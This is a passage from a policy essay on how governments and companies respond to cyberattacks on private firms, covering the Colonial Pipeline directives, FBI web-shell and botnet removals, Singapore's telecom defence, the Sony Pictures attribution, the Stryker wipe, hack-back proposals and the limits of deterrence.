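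TSA issued the July rules quickly, and The Record reported that operators' complaints then forced it to make them more flexible. A year later, TSA (2022) replaced many of the detailed instructions with required results and let companies choose how to achieve them. One required result was to separate business computers from pipeline controls well enough that either could keep working if hackers got into the other. This would have helped Colonial in May 2021, when it closed the pipeline because it couldn't be sure that the separation had held.

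TSA has kept renewing the directives, and the second series was still mandatory in January 2026, according to TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026). A critical pipeline company must get TSA's approval for its security plan, test its attack response plan at least once a year, and submit a yearly plan for assessing its own defences. TSA expected about 100 companies to spend 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork for these rules and a separate voluntary review. That is around 800 hours each, or less than half a year's work for one employee. The estimate leaves out the cost of the defences themselves. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the rules work, because TSA treats the companies' submissions as sensitive security information, for much the same reason that the NRC keeps its guidance for reactors secret.

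### The FBI deletes files on private servers

In April 2021, a month before the Colonial attack, the FBI had intervened much more directly in private networks, deleting malicious files from the servers of hundreds of companies and other organisations without first asking the owners.

The files came from a campaign against Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. Since January, hackers had been using flaws unknown to Microsoft, which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium. On each server the hackers left a web shell, a small program that let them return and send the server commands over the internet. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released fixes on March 2, and other hackers then rushed to attack servers whose owners hadn't installed the fixes. According to some press accounts, the attacks affected at least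 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide.

The FBI and CISA first tried advice, publishing instructions on March 10. Owners removed thousands of web shells, but a scan on March 31 found hundreds still in place. In warrant papers, an FBI agent predicted that most of the remaining owners would do nothing. The web shells had unusual names that made them hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove them. *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021) later asked a federal court in Houston to make the warrant papers public.

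The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B), a rule of criminal procedure that since 2016 has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts, so agents don't need a separate warrant in each. Because a search warrant is for collecting evidence rather than repairing computers, the FBI proposed to copy each web shell as evidence, using the hackers' own passwords, and then send it a command that would make the server delete it. Agents tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert to make sure it would do no other harm.

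The warrant papers gave the FBI 14 days from April 9 to carry out the operation. They also let it wait up to 30 days before notifying the owners, in case the hackers heard about the operation and changed their methods. The FBI finished early and announced the operation on April 13. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* pointed out that the bureau had neither informed the owners nor obtained their consent. The bureau then tried to email the owners, or their internet providers if it couldn't find an address.

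The operation closed hundreds of back doors but left the servers' original flaws in place. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for anything else the hackers had left behind. The warrant barred agents from copying other content or changing how the servers worked. These limits made the intrusion much easier to justify, because agents had no chance to read anyone's email. They also meant that an owner who ignored the FBI's message could be hacked again the same week.

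The bureau has since used the same rule against botnets that foreign states built from other people's equipment. In 2022 it removed malware from firewall devices that Russian military intelligence used to control a botnet. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an agent asked for a warrant to search home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had joined into what investigators called the KV botnet. The hackers were Chinese and used the routers to hide where their attacks on American infrastructure came from. The FBI removed the malware from hundreds of routers in the winter of 2023–24, but restarting a router undid the protection the FBI had added. Security researchers later reported that the hackers were rebuilding the botnet. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted another Chinese spying tool from more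 than 4,000 American computers.

Botnet operations protect companies unconnected to the infected machines by stopping the attacker from using those machines against them. They resemble the invented example's operation against the attacker that 40 companies shared, except that the machines are in the United States and belong to innocent people. The case for acting without the owners' consent is strong, because a router's owner loses very little when the FBI deletes a file, would seldom notice the infection, and has almost no reason to spend time removing it to protect a power company. But the benefit may last only until the attacker finds more old routers.

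### A hundred defenders in four telephone companies

Singapore has published the best account of state teams working inside private networks during an attack by a suspected foreign state. The Record describes the attacker, UNC3886, as linked to China, but Singapore's government has not publicly blamed any country. The group targeted all four of Singapore's main telecommunications operators, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. In one case it used a previously unknown flaw to get past a firewall, and in another it hid with software that switches off normal security tools.

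The companies noticed the intruders and told the authorities, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). The government responded with Operation Cyber Guardian, which lasted more than eleven months and involved more than 100 people from six agencies, including the armed forces and the internal security service. Some teams searched for the attackers inside the companies' networks. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) credited a classified plan that agencies had written in 2020, which sets out what government and companies should each do during an attack. The agencies had practised the plan for several years but had never used it in a real operation before.

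The attackers stole a small amount of technical data and reached a few critical systems, but they didn't interrupt service, and the government found no evidence that they had taken customers' records. Defenders closed the entry points they had found, though the minister warned that the group would try to return. These results look much better than those of the American carriers in the Salt Typhoon case. The comparison is weak evidence for Singapore's method, however, because the government was reporting on its own work, nobody knows how far the attackers would have got without that work, and Singapore had only four main companies to defend.

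Official accounts describe the operation as a partnership and don't mention any legal order, but the companies knew what the law allows. The Government of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018), as first passed, lets investigators of a serious incident scan a company's computers, copy data from them and enter its premises after reasonable notice. They can order the owner to remove malicious software, install a fix or disconnect a machine. Refusing without a reasonable excuse can lead to a fine of up to 25,000 Singapore dollars or two years in prison.

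Officials normally need the owner's consent to take equipment away. They can override a refusal if the investigation needs the equipment, no less disruptive method would work, and the benefit outweighs the harm to the owner's business. They must consult the owner before deciding, but when both sides know that officials can insist, the owner's cooperation is voluntary only in a limited sense. In more urgent cases, a minister can order any person or organisation to take whatever measures are necessary against a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or national security.

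### Australia's last resort and Japan's attack on the attacker

Australian officials wanted the power to insist on helping because a company had kept them out. Rachel Noble, who then ran the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, told a parliamentary committee in June 2021 that the agency had learned of a nationally significant attack from the news. It then spent nearly a week negotiating with the company's lawyers for basic information. Two weeks after the attack, the agency could still offer only general advice, and the company's network was still down. Three months later, hackers got in again. Noble didn't name the company, so its side of the story is missing.

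Parliament changed the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act that December. If a serious attack on essential infrastructure threatens the country's security or its social or economic stability, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information from the company or order it to act. As a last resort, the minister can have the Directorate itself work on the company's systems. The prime minister and defence minister must both agree, the company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the attack properly, and the measures must be proportionate and technically feasible. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days and doesn't allow the Directorate to hack back at the attacker.

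The minister normally has to consult the company, but doesn't need its consent. Microsoft and other technology firms objected that outsiders who didn't know a complicated network could make an emergency worse. This objection is serious, especially for a cloud company whose systems serve thousands of customers at once, but it is less persuasive for a small utility with two computer technicians. There is no publicly known case of the Directorate taking over a company's response, so there are no results by which to judge the power. The power may have made companies quicker to cooperate, but that is hard to observe from outside.

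Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, deals mainly with the attacker's computers. Police can break into and disable a server that hackers are using for a serious attack, even if it is abroad. The prime minister can order the Self-Defence Forces to join in against especially sophisticated and organised foreign attacks. An independent commission normally has to approve each operation beforehand. Officials don't need consent from the victim, since they aren't entering its network, or from the server's owner, who may be another victim.

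The law also requires operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks, and lets the government collect data on internet traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan, either by agreement with a company or, if the commission approves, without one. Computers must sort the data automatically and keep only technical details such as network addresses, not the content of messages. This gives the government the view of attacks that Alexander said the American government lacked, but it reduces privacy in a way that American companies and voters have resisted. The law takes effect in stages through 2027, so it's too early to say how well it works. Disabling a server abroad can stop an attack in progress, but it won't remove an intruder who is already inside a company, and the foreign government may treat it as an attack on its territory.

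### When the company calls

Officials can help only after they learn of an attack. Colonial called within hours, but many companies call their lawyers first. Congress passed a law in 2022 to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the legal deadline for writing the detailed rule, and in July it expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported in *US* that companies were still waiting for the rule on September 28.

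Even a finished rule would be too slow for an emergency like Colonial's. The company found the ransom note early on Friday, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen early on Monday. By then it had paid the ransom, and the pipeline had been shut for three days. A report on the payment comes too late to influence the decision to pay. Reports filed by these deadlines are useful for warning other companies and counting attacks, but a victim that wants help has to call much sooner than the law requires.

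Advice is the least expensive help to give and the easiest to accept. CISA can send the same instructions to thousands of companies without a dispute over who controls the network. Advice was enough for most of the Exchange victims. It doesn't help owners who don't read it or can't carry it out, and they are often the ones in most danger. It also depends on CISA having enough staff to respond to companies. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported that the agency, which had already lost staff, would roll back services for infrastructure companies.

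A team of specialists can do what an inexperienced owner can't, but such teams are always scarce. Defending four Singaporean companies occupied more than 100 specialists for most of a year, and Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American carriers. A large company can hire Mandiant, as Colonial did, so public teams would do more good at places like the Littleton utility. The government should bill any firm it helps that can afford to pay, because free help would give the firm less reason to keep its own experts.

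Once a team arrives, the usual dispute is over who gives the orders. The company wants to restart, while investigators want to leave infected machines untouched so that they can study them. Singapore's law lets an official order the owner to stop using a computer so that it can be studied. Intelligence officers may also want to watch the intruder before shutting it out. All of these aims can be reasonable, and someone has to choose between them under pressure. Singapore's agencies and companies had divided up the work years earlier. American agencies and infrastructure companies could do the same with a short written agreement on who may enter the network, what they may copy and who decides when to restart. The company should normally make that last decision, since it knows how its equipment will behave and will be responsible for the result.

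Acting without consent makes sense in two situations. In the first, the government removes one known file from many machines whose owners haven't responded. The FBI has shown that it can do this with little risk, although owners may wrongly conclude that their systems are now safe. In the second, a vital service is under attack and its owner can't cope or won't cooperate. Officials would then have to make large changes to a network they barely know, and a mistake could cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Australia's strict conditions seem about right for this second situation, but they take time to satisfy, so officials should start meeting them while still trying to persuade the company.

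Relieving the public shortage requires no access to the company's network, works whoever the attacker is, and can begin before anyone knows what happened. It creates little moral hazard, because the help goes to motorists and patients while the company still bears its losses. But it doesn't fix the company's systems, and it often relieves only part of the shortage. Trucks could replace only a small part of the Colonial pipeline's capacity, and nothing comparable exists for a telephone network or a regional power grid.

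Those services need a substitute ready in advance. In *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, Geller (2026) reports that the United States has been shifting its strategy from preventing attacks towards recovering from them, and that CISA's acting director now regards major disruptions as inevitable. Recovery requires spare equipment, tested backups, and people who know how to run the system by hand. Blount told the senators that Colonial would look into manual operation while some of the people who knew how to do it were still available to ask.

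## Naming and punishing the attacker: Sony Pictures and other cases

Repairing a victim's network does not stop the attackers from targeting another. Even people who expect a lot from companies usually leave it to the state to identify and punish attackers. The best-known precedent is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The American government named the attacker in less than four weeks but took almost four years to charge anybody.

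### A comedy about killing Kim Jong-un

When Sony Pictures staff came to work on November 24, 2014, their screens showed a red skeleton and a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Malicious software was already erasing their files. Fortune magazine reported that the software wiped 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. Sony had to take its entire network offline.

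The hackers had copied a great deal of data before wiping any, and they released it over the next few weeks. The leaks included several unreleased films, executives' salaries and embarrassing emails, and the Social Security numbers of about 47,000 people, among them employees and actors. The hackers also wanted Sony to drop *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits journalists to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. On December 16 they threatened attacks like those of September 11, 2001, on cinemas that showed the film, according to East County Magazine's *FBI Issues Statement Confirming North Korea Launched Cyber Attacks on Sony* (2014). The Department of Homeland Security knew of no credible plot, but the biggest cinema chains refused to show the film. On December 17 Sony cancelled its Christmas release.

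On December 19 the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. *Sony Hacking*, an ABC News report (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014), called this a rare statement and a big step. The Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives the FBI's three technical reasons. The wiping software shared lines of code, encryption methods and deletion methods with earlier North Korean software. It contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean ones. The tools also resembled those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI held back other evidence to protect its sources. It also praised Sony for reporting the attack within hours.

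President Obama told reporters the same day that Sony had "made a mistake" by withdrawing the film, and that he wished the company had spoken to him first. He said he didn't want a foreign dictator imposing censorship in the United States. Sony Pictures' chief executive, Michael Lynton, replied on CNN that the cinemas had dropped the film and that the company had talked to the White House. Four days later Sony reversed its decision, and *The Interview* opened online and at about 300 cinemas, most of them independent.

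Obama was asking private companies to take a risk for everybody's benefit. A studio that refuses to give in to blackmail makes the next studio a less attractive target, but it can't charge the next studio for that. A cinema chain had even less reason to resist, since it stood to lose a week of Christmas revenue and perhaps face lawsuits if anyone got hurt. The government told these companies what it thought they should do but didn't offer to insure them. The blackmail had at least some success, since another studio promptly abandoned a thriller set in North Korea.

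### Passwords in a folder called "Password"

Sony's security had some obvious flaws. The leaked files included a folder named "Password" that held the passwords to company systems in readable form. A few months before the attack, an outside audit found that the staff responsible for watching the network weren't monitoring one firewall and more than 100 other devices.

In 2007 the studio's information security director, Jason Spaltro, told CIO magazine, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." The invented manufacturer used the same reasoning to turn down Measure B. This reasoning is sound for a company considering only its own losses, but it leaves out any harm to the 47,000 people whose Social Security numbers Sony was keeping.

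Better basic security might still not have kept North Korea out. Joseph Demarest, then a senior FBI cyber official, told a Senate committee that the malware would probably have got past 90 percent of the defences in private industry. Kevin Mandia, whose firm Sony had hired to investigate, called the attack unprecedented and said no company could have been fully prepared for it. Sony had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the FBI had less reason to favour the company. Both men were talking mostly about the initial break-in. Once the hackers were inside, stored passwords and unmonitored devices made it easier for them to move around and harder for Sony to notice them. Sony could have fixed both problems cheaply.

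Sony reported spending about $41 million on investigation and repairs in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It later agreed to pay up to $8 million to settle employees' claims over their stolen data. These sums do not include lost film revenue or the damage to the studio's relations with people its executives had insulted by email.

### The doubters

Many security experts didn't believe the FBI at first. Hackers copy each other's code and work through the same hijacked machines, so two of the bureau's three reasons could also have fit an imitator. An early email to Sony executives had demanded money without mentioning the film. Norse, a security company, blamed a group that included a former Sony employee and presented its theory to the FBI in late December.

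The bureau stood by its conclusion and released a little more evidence. In January 2015 its director, James Comey, said the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, revealing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, which would explain why the government was confident and why it did not give its reasons. By March, Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer who had been sceptical, accepted that North Korea seemed to be responsible.

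The most detailed public evidence came in a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages that the Justice Department released in September 2018. In it, an FBI agent explained how the email and social media accounts used to send malicious messages to Sony's staff led to Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked in China for a North Korean front company. Shared accounts and code also linked the Sony attack to WannaCry and to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. No court has tested this evidence because Park has never stood trial, but no comparable evidence supports Norse's theory.

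The sceptics had good reason to want more evidence than the FBI published in December 2014. They turned out to be wrong because the government had evidence that no private analyst could lawfully collect. The public must therefore take much of an early official accusation on trust, and a mistaken one would do serious harm.

### What Sony got from the government

Obama had promised a proportional response at a time and place of America's choosing. On January 2, 2015, he signed an order under which the Treasury imposed sanctions on ten individuals and three North Korean organisations, including the country's main military intelligence agency. Officials acknowledged that they weren't accusing the ten individuals of hacking Sony. North Korea's few internet connections had failed for several hours on December 22. A congressional committee chairman later described this as American retaliation, but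 the administration never confirmed that.

The 2018 complaint charged Park with conspiracy, and the Treasury sanctioned him and the front company. An indictment made public in February 2021 added two more North Koreans and described schemes to steal over $1.3 billion from banks and companies around the world. None of the three is in American custody.

The government didn't prevent the attack, even though the NSA was reportedly inside North Korea's networks while the hackers spent about two months exploring Sony's. According to the New York Times, officials saw the early break-in attempts but didn't grasp how serious they were. The government also paid none of Sony's costs. It investigated the attack, publicly attributed it to a foreign state, and imposed penalties on others. The attribution was useful to Sony because journalists were mocking the company for its passwords, but it didn't help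 recover the emails.

Some victims received a weaker government response than Sony did. In February 2014 hackers wiped computers at the casino company Las Vegas Sands, whose owner had suggested setting off a nuclear bomb in the Iranian desert as a warning. Press reports put the damage at more than $40 million, about as much as Sony's repairs. The director of national intelligence did not publicly name Iran until a year later, and no charges or sanctions followed specifically for that attack. The Sony attack involved a film, threats to audiences and celebrities' emails, which may explain the difference in response better than the amount of harm does.

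### Banks that wanted help abroad

Floods of junk traffic began knocking the websites of large American banks offline in December 2011, and did so almost weekly from September 2012 to May 2013. According to a 2016 indictment, the attackers were seven Iranians who worked for ITSecTeam and Mersad, two private computer companies that worked for the Iranian government, including its Revolutionary Guards. They attacked 46 companies, mostly in finance, on at least 176 days. Some floods reached 140 gigabits a second, up to three times what a victim's connections could carry. Customers couldn't reach their accounts online, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars responding to the attacks.

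In January 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that the banks were pressing the government to stop the attacks, arguing that a company can't be expected to fight a foreign state alone. Less than two years earlier, bankers had dismissed Alexander's offer to put NSA equipment on their networks. The two positions are consistent, because the banks thought they knew their own systems better than officials did but couldn't deal with Iran themselves.

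The Washington Post later reported that officials had considered breaking into the attackers' network in Iran, but thought this might provoke something worse. Instead, they asked about 120 countries to help cut off the junk traffic. Much of it came from ordinary web servers that the Iranians had hijacked, so stopping it took tedious work by many people who had no part in the dispute. The government also gave the banks technical information about the machines involved. It brought formal charges nearly three years after the main campaign ended, and imposed sanctions on ITSecTeam in 2017.

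The government was probably right to hold back. Nobody died, the attackers took no money, and the banks were able to buy more capacity. But the banks bore the cost of a decision they had no part in. Officials and journalists widely saw the campaign as Iran's revenge for American sanctions and for Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian nuclear equipment. If so, the banks were paying for the effects of their government's foreign policy as well as for their own security.

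### Forty thousand laptops

The same complaint is stronger in the case of Stryker, a Michigan medical device maker. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11, hackers wiped Stryker's computers around the world. RANE's *FBI Seizes Infrastructure of Iran-Linked Group Behind Stryker Hack* (2026) described this as the first major Iranian cyberattack in retaliation for the strikes. A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and said the attack was revenge for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies.

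According to RANE, a risk analysis firm, the hackers probably used password-stealing software to get an administrator's login for Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage their staff's devices, and then sent a command to erase the devices. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops. Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped, and the company didn't fully recover until the first week of April, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Some surgical procedures didn't go ahead with Stryker's products.

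Stryker hasn't published a total cost. Its sales grew by 2.6 percent in the first quarter, compared with at least 10 percent in every quarter of 2025, and were about $317 million below analysts' expectations. The shortfall doesn't measure the loss, because the company expected to make up the sales later in the year and kept its annual forecast.

On March 19, eight days after the attack on Stryker, the Justice Department announced that it had seized four internet domains. It said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used them to publish stolen data, claim credit for attacks and call for the killing of dissidents. The State Department's standing offer of up to $10 million for information about state-directed hackers also covered the case. Stryker thanked the government for the seizures.

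Handala's website was back the next day. *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (Vicens, 2026) quotes Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that dozens of earlier takedowns had "never slowed them down significantly." The seizures targeted Handala's publicity, so they could hardly have restored any laptops or stopped the next attack. But they did put the government's accusation on the record in an FBI affidavit.

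In August the United States took further action, though against other hackers. Prosecutors charged 17 members of an Iranian company over break-ins at universities, companies and government agencies (ABC News, *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say*, 2026). On August 24 the Treasury announced sanctions on at least six men it accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry. Prosecutors had charged four of them a week earlier with breaking into email accounts connected to American agencies and the United Nations, not with wiping Stryker's laptops (Greig, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, 2026).

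Stryker could probably have done more to protect a very powerful login, for example by requiring a second administrator to approve a mass wipe. But it had no say over the war, and nothing it had done had made it an enemy of Iran. When a government's actions abroad provoke reprisals against a company at home, the government has a stronger duty to respond, and perhaps to help cover the company's costs, than when a criminal gang attacks the company for money.

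### Why a company may not hit back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission or to damage it deliberately. The Act has an exception for authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but none for victims. A company that traces its stolen files to a server and deletes them there breaks the same law as the thief. If the server is abroad, the company probably breaks that country's law as well.

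Bloomberg reported that, despite the ban, a JPMorgan Chase employee suggested at a February 2013 meeting working from offshore to hit the servers behind the bank attacks. Federal investigators later found that someone had disabled some of those servers, and the FBI looked into whether American companies were involved. JPMorgan denied doing it.

The law protects innocent people whose machines an attacker has hijacked. The Sony hackers reportedly released some of the stolen data through the network of a hotel in Bangkok. If Sony had struck the computer that leaked the data, it would have hit the hotel. In the bank attacks, the hijacked servers belonged to businesses that did not know they were part of a campaign.

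A skilled attacker can also leave false clues. When malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, parts of it closely resembled North Korean code. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A company that had retaliated on the first evidence would have struck North Korea, a nuclear-armed country, for an attack it did not commit.

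It is less clear how likely such a mistake is to start a war. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 pairs had fought in cyberspace, usually with restraint. But governments made those choices, and they could weigh one clash against the rest of the two countries' relations. A film studio doesn't know what its government is negotiating at the time. The foreign state may also refuse to believe that the company acted alone, and retaliate against a different company.

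Companies are much freer to name an attacker than to strike back. They often name one before governments do, as Mandiant did with the Chinese army in 2013, and they can be right. But they can't impose sanctions or indict anyone, and under the usual reading of international law only a state may take countermeasures against another state. Private accusations also rely partly on official ones. In *Handala Hack*, an intelligence brief for the company Dataminr, Miller-Osborn (2026) linked Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry with high confidence, partly because of the Justice Department's action in March. Independent tracking by other security firms supported the same conclusion. When one accuser relies on another, though, the number of accusers overstates the evidence.

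### Licensed hackers

The argument for letting companies do more begins with the fact that most attacks bring no charges, sanctions or counterattack from the government. Some companies also know the attackers' machines better than any agency does because they own the networks the attackers pass through. According to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, some large firms have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's, and many victims are eager to strike back. Smith's social contract argument also supports giving companies a larger role.

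The most cautious version of this idea was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, introduced in October 2017. It would have given the victim of a persistent break-in a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor the attacker. The company would have had to notify an FBI-led task force first and wait for an acknowledgement. It could not have destroyed other people's data, endangered public safety or intruded on innocent third parties' computers. The protection would have expired after two years.

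The bill didn't pass, and neither did a new version in 2019. Coley, who thinks companies shouldn't have to defend themselves against foreign states, considered the proposed laws of that period too ambitious and impractical. The ban on disturbing third parties was sensible, but it would have ruled out the many cases in which the attacker is working through somebody else's machine. The bill offered no protection from civil lawsuits and couldn't offer any from foreign courts. It required no proof that a company was competent, so a careless company could have used it as freely as a bank with an excellent security team.

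The Constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque, which allowed private ships to capture British vessels for profit during the War of 1812. The owners posted a bond, a court decided whether each capture was lawful, and the owners and crew shared the proceeds. The United States hasn't issued any letters since that war. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive them against foreign cybercriminals.

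The prospect of profit makes the privateering model attractive but also limits where it would work. A licensed company could recover money from a gang that steals cryptocurrency. But if a spy agency has stolen an aircraft design, the company has nothing to capture and sell, and taking back the file wouldn't remove the other copies. Courts would also find it harder to review what the company did. A privateer brought its prize into port, where a judge could examine it and hear the owner. A disabled server stays abroad, and its owner may never learn who disabled it.

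The Trump administration made the bomber argument official policy in March 2026, though only in general terms. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) says companies "should not have to fend off" military and intelligence adversaries alone. It also promises to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks," while calling for fewer regulations and warning against turning defence into a costly checklist. The strategy therefore shifts some of the responsibility for punishing attackers towards companies while requiring less of them in protecting themselves. It doesn't define how serious an attack must be before the government steps in, and it sets aside no money. PYMNTS, a financial news site, noted that it left the companies' role unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*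 (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier policy.

On August 12, President Trump signed a memorandum setting out the details, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme in which approved American companies may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to spy on or disrupt them. An ordinary business can pass information about an attack to one of these companies, which then proposes an operation. The operation can go ahead only if two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, approve it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force under international law. Each approved company must sign a contract with one of the two departments, which can require a bond of at least $1 million.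 A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it.

Hardy (2026) writes in *Missed the Marque* that coverage of the memorandum quickly turned to privateers. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) uses the other popular label in its title. Neither label fits very well, because the companies get no share of a prize and can't choose their own targets, and victims still can't strike back on their own authority. The companies work as government contractors, and the memorandum describes their work in terms that match the law-enforcement exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

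The programme targets only foreign groups that are neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. That excludes North Korea's military hackers, so the programme would not have helped Sony. It suits targets like DarkSide, the gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline.

Groups that work partly for a state are much harder to classify. ITSecTeam and Mersad were private companies that attacked banks for Iran, but they may not have been wholly operated under Iran's direction. The memorandum requires officials to assume that a group isn't wholly operated under a state's direction unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is. Its prohibition is narrower than CSIS's reading, which covers any state-associated group, so a gang that does occasional jobs for Russian intelligence could qualify as a target. The presumption makes it easier to act quickly, but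 it also means that a contractor may attack a group more readily when the government knows less about it.

Russia is the obvious difficulty because criminals and officials there are hard to tell apart (DiMolfetta, 2026, *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*). Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported similar warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. CSIS adds that establishing whether a group is criminal or state-run could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. It proposes a list of approved targets for companies, a year of legal protection from Congress, and a small trial that begins with seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. These are good suggestions, particularly the trial, since seizing the wrong cryptocurrency wallet is easier to reverse than wrecking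 the wrong server. Companies also worry that criminals, especially drug cartels, will come after their staff.

Having officials review every operation resolves many of the objections to hacking back. It also takes away much of the speed that was supposed to be the advantage of using companies, but the extra staff may still be worth having. The first status report is due in February 2027 and goes to White House officials, so outsiders may have to wait for evidence.

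Companies can also help against a foreign state without breaking into anyone's systems. Before the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had tried to influence the 2016 election. Microsoft and Facebook, meanwhile, removed Russian operatives from their own services. Reiber, a former Pentagon official who describes these operations in *A Public, Private War*, wants the government and companies to plan them together, with the government taking the risk whenever its own tools would be enough. This arrangement needs no new licence because each side uses powers it already has, but it depends on the company owning something the attacker uses, which Sony didn't.

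### Does punishment deter?

A government has reason not to attack a company if the expected punishment outweighs the gain. The expected punishment is the chance of being identified multiplied by the severity of the penalty. American investigators have become good at identifying attackers, but the penalties are often light. An arrest warrant has little effect on hackers who never leave Pyongyang, and North Korea was already under so many sanctions in 2015 that adding ten more names can have made little difference.

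North Korea continued its cyberattacks after Sony, with the Bangladesh Bank theft in 2016 and WannaCry in 2017. In February 2025, the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. North Korea isn't publicly known to have attacked another American studio as it did Sony. Deterrence might be the reason, but it's equally possible that no other studio has provoked it as much, or that stealing money is more useful to it than threatening cinemas.

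The bank attacks are no better evidence that punishment works, because the main campaign stopped in May 2013, almost three years before any charges. Iran elected a new president that June and was soon negotiating over its nuclear programme. It seems more likely that Iran stopped because it wanted sanctions relief than because it feared prosecution.

China provides the best case for deterrence. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel, and in the summer of 2015 officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. That September President Xi Jinping, on a state visit to Washington, agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that it was detecting about 90 percent fewer break-ins by Chinese groups than two years earlier.

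But the decline had begun in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the army and campaign against corruption. Some of the hackers may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China had broken the agreement, during a trade war that left it with less to gain from compliance. At most, this suggests that a threat can change a government's conduct for a few years if that government values its trade with America and has not yet been punished.

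Pressure can also work on a government that shelters criminals. After the Colonial attack, the United States pressed Russia for months, and in January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil. A US official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

Iran's conduct in 2026 is discouraging. According to the March strategy, the president had made "targeting Americans a hazardous business," but hackers wiped Stryker's laptops five days after the strategy's release. Two of the men sanctioned in August had been sanctioned before, which suggests that the earlier sanctions didn't stop their work. In December, The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reported that the hackers had widened their attacks on industrial controls from one manufacturer's equipment to several.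 But a country that American aircraft have already bombed has little reason to fear sanctions, so these attacks are weak evidence of how sanctions work in peacetime.

All of this evidence has a serious gap because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. The public hears about the attackers whom threats failed to stop. Researchers can't know what would have happened without the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers, and a fall in detected break-ins may mean that attackers got better at hiding. Few attacks on companies have been severely punished, so the record mostly tests weak penalties and doesn't show that stronger ones would fail too.

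Punishment has uses even when it doesn't deter. Criminal charges can keep a hacker from travelling, sanctions can make stolen money harder to spend, and an operation like the one against the Internet Research Agency can stop an attacker for a few critical days. But these benefits are too uncertain for a company to count on when deciding how well to protect itself. North Korea's hackers were free to keep working after the US government named them, and Sony still had to rebuild its network.

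## Paying for the damage

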